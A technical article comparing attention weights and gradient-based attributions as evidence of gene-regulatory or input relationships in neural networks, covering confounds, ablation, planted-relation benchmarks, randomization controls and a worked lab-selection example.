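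Kendiukhov also found that making these heads' attention weights uniform changed Geneformer's outputs 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. The heads could therefore be important for predicting hidden genes, which Geneformer learned to do, without being useful for finding the targets of a perturbation.

### Where attention beat correlation

In RPE1 cells, which come from the human retina, however, attention clearly beat correlation. Kendiukhov had 1,251 silenced genes to test there, and attention had an AUC of 0.75 in one late layer and 0.78 in an earlier one, against 0.66 for correlation. In leukemia cells in which experimenters had turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. A study that used only one of these datasets could have reported that attention is better than correlation, worse or no different.

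Attention did better than correlation in RPE1 cells, but this no longer looked like evidence of regulation once Kendiukhov considered three features of single genes. Variance alone had an AUC of 0.87, and all three features together had 0.94. Adding attention raised this by 0.0001. When Kendiukhov compared affected genes with similar unaffected ones, attention and correlation were almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.56. Attention had apparently done better because it was more closely related to the single-gene features.

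Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no positive control, a case where the true causal links are known and the tests find them. The tests could therefore be missing real information about pairs of genes, but they do detect differences between cell types and between scores, so a complete failure is unlikely. In these experiments, attention didn't outperform gene-level features, which it would have to do before anyone should treat it as a map of regulation.

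### A disagreement without gradients

The 2026 ADHD study of gene activity in blood found a sharper disagreement between attention and other measures. It used a graph attention network, in which each gene receives information only from the genes linked to it in a graph. None of the 20 genes with the most attention were in the top 20 by SHAP or by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does when one gene's values are shuffled. Correlations between the rankings were as low as −0.57.

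Two unrelated top-20 lists from 1,000 genes usually have no genes in common, so an overlap of zero isn't remarkable by itself. The negative correlation is more informative, because random noise would pull a correlation toward zero, not below it. Attention weights in this network seem to have been higher for genes that the other measure ranked low, possibly because a gene with few neighbors divides its attention among those few, so each gets a large weight whether or not it matters to the prediction.

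Neither permutation importance nor SHAP is a plain input gradient, so the study can't show whether gradients would have agreed with attention or with the other measures. Kendiukhov's tests didn't include input gradients either.

### Could the same confound explain gradient scores?

Gradients could have the same problem as attention with gene-level features. A network that learns to reproduce gene activity reduces its training error most by getting the variable genes right, so derivatives with respect to those genes may be large even if the genes regulate nothing. Suppose a network summarizes a cell with one number, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and predicts each gene j as wⱼz. The derivative of prediction j with respect to input i is wᵢwⱼ. Ranking the input genes by the size of this derivative gives the same order for every predicted gene, because the order depends only on the size of wᵢ. The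 Jacobian looks like a table of relationships between pairs of genes, but all its entries are calculated from one weight per gene.

The way Ota trained version II makes this a serious possibility. For each gene, Ota asks the network to predict

log₂((activity in this cell + 1) / (average activity in undisturbed cells + 1)).

The network already receives the gene's activity in this cell as an input, and it can learn the average, which is a constant. It could therefore predict the change by subtracting that average from the gene's activity. It doesn't have to learn how genes regulate each other to do this task, although Ota writes that it does. It can't simply copy all 2,361 values, because it compresses them into a much smaller summary. This compression favors keeping information about the genes that vary most.

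The measured effects may depend on variance too. Ota describes them as the absolute log change of each gene, averaged over the perturbed cells. If the absolute value is taken in each cell before averaging, random ups and downs don't cancel. A gene that doesn't respond to the perturbation but fluctuates around its usual level with a standard deviation of 1 would have an average effect of about 0.8, and one with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have an average effect of about 0.16. Variable genes would then have both large measured effects and large gradients, and the correlation of 0.82 could arise even if the model had learned little or nothing about regulation.

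The low correlation for simulated knockdown doesn't fully fit this explanation, because lowering one input in the simple network above would also change the most variable genes most. But if Ota correlated signed changes, positive and negative ones could have offset each other. Setting an input to zero may also have made the real network behave erratically, as Ota suggests.

Two checks would help settle this. The first ranks genes by their variance in undisturbed cells and compares that ranking with the measured effects. If the correlation is also around 0.8, gradient importance has added little, and a partial correlation controlling for variance would show how much. The second compares the gradient importance computed for TFRC with the effects measured for GFI1B. If this mismatched pair agrees as well as the correct one, the score reflects which genes change easily in general rather than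 what either perturbation does. The same check would work for attention if GFI1B's row were replaced with that of an unrelated gene.

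## Tests that can decide which ranking to trust

When attention and gradients rank the same pairs differently, at least one ranking is wrong or the two measure different things. Agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, because both can contain the same error, such as putting the most variable genes first. Neely and colleagues also rejected agreement as a way to evaluate attention. Choosing between the rankings therefore requires a third source of evidence.

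A researcher can test whether a model's prediction for gene B depends on gene A by changing the model's input for A and checking whether the prediction changes. But to test whether A regulates B in a cell, the researcher needs an experiment on cells or a set of known regulatory links.

### Removing inputs

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used ablation to test attention in networks that sort texts into five or ten classes. They left the words in place, set the attention weights of some positions to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and reran only the part of the network after the attention layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

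The first experiment removed one position at a time. In recurrent networks with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of the texts, neither removal changed the model's decision.

They then removed positions from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. One ranking used the attention weights and another used the derivative of the decision score with respect to each weight. In all 16 networks they tested that mix information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision in fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without this mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

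These are not input gradients, so the result doesn't show that input gradients rank words better than attention does. Part of the gap may arise because attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a position counts for or against the decision. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and would produce scores of −1, 4 and 1 if each received all the attention. The weighted average is 0.9, so the network chooses the positive class. Removing the first position, which has the most attention, and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the score to 2.8, because the first position's score is negative. Removing the second position instead lowers the score to −0.43 and changes the decision. The derivatives with respect to the weights are −1, 4 and 1, so they rank the second position first.

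Ablation can mislead when the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) cites evidence that this favors rankings made by removing inputs. Leave-one-out may therefore do best on a deletion test partly because both use the same unnatural inputs. Setting a gene's activity to zero may cause a similar problem, as Ota suspected when the simulated knockdowns failed. Replacing the activity with values from other cells is a milder change, though it can still create combinations that no real cell has.

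Redundant inputs cause a different problem, because they hide each other. Suppose either of two transcription factors is enough to activate a gene, so the output is 1 if at least one is present. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and both get a score of 0. Removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher can detect this by computing

f(both present) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

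The result would be 0 if the two effects simply added up. With 500 inputs, however, there are 124,750 such pairs to remove.

Redundancy seems to be common. For 47 percent of sentence pairs, no single deletion changed the answer of the transformer without softmax that Tongloy and colleagues built. Recording the change in probability instead of the final answer helps a little. Removing random groups of inputs, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with passages, can take out redundant inputs at the same time.

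### Planted relations

Real data rarely come with a correct answer for which parts of the input a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognizes birds. An outline of the bird isn't a safe reference, because the network may also use the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating data from a rule they know or by building the network themselves.

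Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the parameters of four LSTMs by hand. Two of them perfectly solve the same task of deciding whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an "a" followed later by a "b". One network counts letters, and the other tracks which state the string has reached. Hao removed the highest-ranked letters until none of the target sequences remained and measured how much of the string had to be removed.

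| Ranking | Counting network | State-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivative | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing one letter at a time | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result in one network and were hardly better than random in the other, although both networks make the same decisions. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Hao's networks are extreme cases, since many of their units are deliberately saturated and have derivatives near zero. Gradients may work better on trained networks. The study also didn't include attention.

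In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) wired image networks so that some inputs could not affect an output. They placed four pictures in a grid and gave each its own classifier, which had no connection to the other three pictures, so any importance a method assigns to those three is wrong. They prefer this to blanking out part of an image, because the shape and location of the blank patch can still influence the network. In one example, Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, highlighted a butterfly that the classifier had no access to. A plain input gradient can't fail this test, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected input is zero. Passing the test doesn't show how well a method ranks the connected inputs.

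Input gradients can mark irrelevant features, as tests on BlockMNIST images show. Each image contains a handwritten digit and an uninformative block, one above the other in random order, and only the digit determines the label. The input gradients singled out the digit in networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the image, but not in networks with standard training.

A simple example explains the failure. If a network looks for the digit in both halves of an image and adds up the evidence, its derivatives are the same in both halves of every image. These derivatives correctly describe the network's sensitivity, since adding part of a digit to the other half would change the output, but they don't show which half led to a particular prediction.

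Few tests with planted links have included both attention and gradients. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) simulated time series in which each variable depends on about three earlier values. They trained transformers to predict the next values, then compared the highest-scoring pairs with the planted links. Their main score was a version of gradient × input with modified derivatives at the attention and normalization layers. For ten variables with linear relationships, it recovered the links with an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for random guesses. For 25 variables with nonlinear relationships, the F1 was 0.60.

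The true links were known in this test because they had been planted. Attention revealed little about them in four-layer transformers. In one-layer transformers, it was much more accurate and agreed better with the gradient-based score, as expected from the formula for a single attention layer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an output's derivative with respect to an input is nonzero only if that input is a direct cause, provided that the model predicts as well as possible, all effects take at least one time step, and no hidden variable creates a false link. Adding hidden variables to the simulations made the results worse. Most gene data don't meet these conditions, because experimenters measure each cell only once and may not measure everything that controls its genes. The good results for time series may therefore not apply to gene networks.

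Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, planted relations in graphs to serve as the reference. These are the links within small house-shaped groups of nodes in one dataset, and the path along which an infection reaches a node in the other. The table gives the AUC for two kinds of graph attention network, GAT and GATv2.

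| Score | Houses, GAT | Houses, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Attention combined along paths | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Plain derivative | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With average attention, the plain derivative would have won three of the four comparisons. When Shin and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path and added up the paths, much as rollout does, attention matched the derivative on the houses and clearly beat it on the infections. The same networks support opposite conclusions, depending on how one combines their attention weights. The ranking of the gradient methods also differed between the two datasets. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) similarly found that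 different methods recover different planted patterns.

The path method favors links close to the node in question, and the houses are small, so ranking links by distance alone might have found many of the right ones. Shin and colleagues compared the scores with random scores but not with scores based on distance.

The definition of the planted answer can also favor one method. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), five of 20 inputs determine the label and the rest are noise. For nonlinear data, the benchmark defines each input's correct importance as gradient × input, computed on the true formula, which gives methods based on gradient × input an advantage. Checking only whether a method ranks the five relevant inputs above the noise would be fairer to attention.

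### Randomized weights and labels

A ranking that describes what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Hao mentions a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues that randomizes a network's layers step by step and tracks how the heatmap changes. If a ranking hardly changes, it depends mostly on the input and the network's design. Attention sinks may partly persist in related checks, since Gu and colleagues found them even on random text.

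Retraining on shuffled labels is a stricter control, because the network still adapts to its training data. Most gene models have no labels, but a researcher can shuffle each gene's activity across the cells independently. This removes the relationships between genes but leaves each gene's average and variance unchanged. If the same pairs still rank highest after retraining, their rank is probably due to properties of single genes.

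Another test is to randomize the reference. Kendiukhov randomly rewired the known regulatory network while keeping each gene's number of links the same. In brain cells, ranking by correlation had an AUC of 0.76 on the real network and 0.69 on the rewired one. In leukemia cells, ranking by attention had AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.63. Most of the apparent success came from identifying genes with many links rather than the right pairs.

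A ranking can be accurate even if randomization barely changes it. For example, ranking pairs of protein residues by their distance along the chain finds many contacts without any training. A large change also doesn't prove that the trained network's ranking is right, because training may have only replaced one error with another.

### Repeated training

Training the same network several times with different random starting values shows how much a ranking depends on chance. If the rankings agree, networks of this type tend to learn the same thing from these data. Agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because the networks may all have learned the same false relationship. Ranking inputs by their variance would also give the same result in every run, because it doesn't depend on the network.

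Rankings may differ between copies of a network because the copies use different inputs, in which case each ranking can be faithful to its own copy. They may also differ because the method gives different results for networks that behave alike, as gradients did in some of Hao's nearly identical LSTMs. Applying the same ablations to each copy helps separate these explanations. If the copies respond alike but their rankings differ, the difference probably comes from the method.

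For questions about the world, averaging the rankings from several copies of the model removes some of the noise. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of m rankings, each with reliability r, has a reliability of mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). The average of five rankings with a reliability of 0.5 each would have a reliability of 0.83.

A consistent rank across examples is another possible sign of a real link. Wang and colleagues found that the planted links had more consistent ranks than the false ones. But the planted links also had higher average ranks, and using consistency as well didn't recover them any better than using average rank alone.

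### Simple baselines

The added-value test measures whether a ranking contains information that simpler scores lack. It requires some reference relations and has four steps:

1. Collect simple scores for each pair, such as distance, correlation, or the variance and average activity of each gene.
2. Fit a model that predicts the reference relations from these scores, and measure its accuracy on data left out of the fitting.
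3. Add the attention or gradient score, fit the model again and measure the accuracy on the same left-out data.
4. Repeat the comparison on resampled data to see how uncertain the gain is.

If random pairs are left out of the fitting data, the model can still learn from the remaining pairs that a certain gene responds to almost everything. Kendiukhov therefore left out whole perturbed genes, then whole target genes, then both, and attention still added practically nothing.

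A test with planted relations also needs a simple baseline. In Wang and colleagues' study, the transformer's gradient-based score had an F1 of 0.91 on the linear time series with 25 variables, while VAR-LiNGAM, a statistical method that assumes linear relationships, reached 1.00. The transformer generally did better on nonlinear data when it had enough examples.

The added-value test doesn't count correct information that the baseline already contains. If a network finds real regulatory links entirely through correlation, its ranking is accurate but adds nothing to a table of correlations, so the biologist could use the table instead. A result of zero also isn't evidence that the ranking is unfaithful to the network, because the network itself may rely on variable genes.

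### A worked decision

Suppose a biologist wants to choose among 500 candidate pairs, each a transcription factor and a possible target, for laboratory tests. The attention and gradient rankings from a gene model have a Spearman correlation of 0.3. Their top-20 lists share four pairs, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. If the pairs were independent, unrelated lists would share four or more only about 0.6 percent of the time. The agreement is probably real, but 16 pairs in each list are missing from the other.

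It makes sense to train the model repeatedly first, because the later tests are hard to interpret if the rankings are mostly noise. The biologist trains five copies and compares each method's top 20 pairs across them. If attention's lists from different copies share only five pairs, an overlap of four with the gradients' list is about as much as one could expect. The biologist would then average each method's scores over the copies and compare the methods again. If each method's lists share 15 pairs across copies, the disagreement between the methods needs an explanation other than noise.

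The next step is to compare both rankings with simple baselines, which takes almost no computation. Suppose the rankings have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the variance of the target genes. Controlling for variance reduces the correlation between the rankings to (0.3 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.07. Variance would then account for nearly all the agreement, and the four shared pairs would deserve no extra trust. If only the attention ranking follows variance, the gradient ranking is the better candidate, though it could still be wrong for another reason. Shuffling the genes' activity and retraining would show whether other properties of single genes have a similar effect.

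The biologist then uses ablation to test what the model uses. The two lists contain 36 different pairs, and the biologist adds 36 random pairs with similar variance. For each pair, they replace the transcription factor's activity with values from other cells and record the change in the predicted target.

| Larger changes than for the random pairs | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Only the pairs from the gradient list | The gradient ranking is more faithful to the model |
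| Only the pairs from the attention list | The attention ranking is more faithful, and the gradients may suffer from saturation |
| Pairs from both lists | Each ranking misses some of what the model uses, so the biologist could combine them |
| Pairs from neither list | Both rankings may be wrong, or redundant factors may hide each other, so the biologist should remove factors in groups |

An engineer who only wants to understand the model could stop here, but the biologist still doesn't know which links exist in cells. If enough of the 500 pairs are known links, the biologist can run the added-value test next. A ranking that adds nothing to the baseline isn't worth testing in the laboratory. Without known links, the biologist can simulate cells with planted links, train the same kind of model on them and see which ranking recovers the links. If one ranking does clearly better, that would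 be a reason to prefer its method, but only to the extent that the simulation resembles real cells.

The last test is the laboratory experiment, which should include pairs from both lists and some matched random pairs. Testing all 36 listed pairs may not be enough to choose between the methods. If the experiment confirmed eight of the 16 pairs found only by gradients and three of the 16 found only by attention, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. With nine against two, it would occur about 2 percent of the time. The four shared pairs are too few to show whether links found by both methods are more likely to be real.
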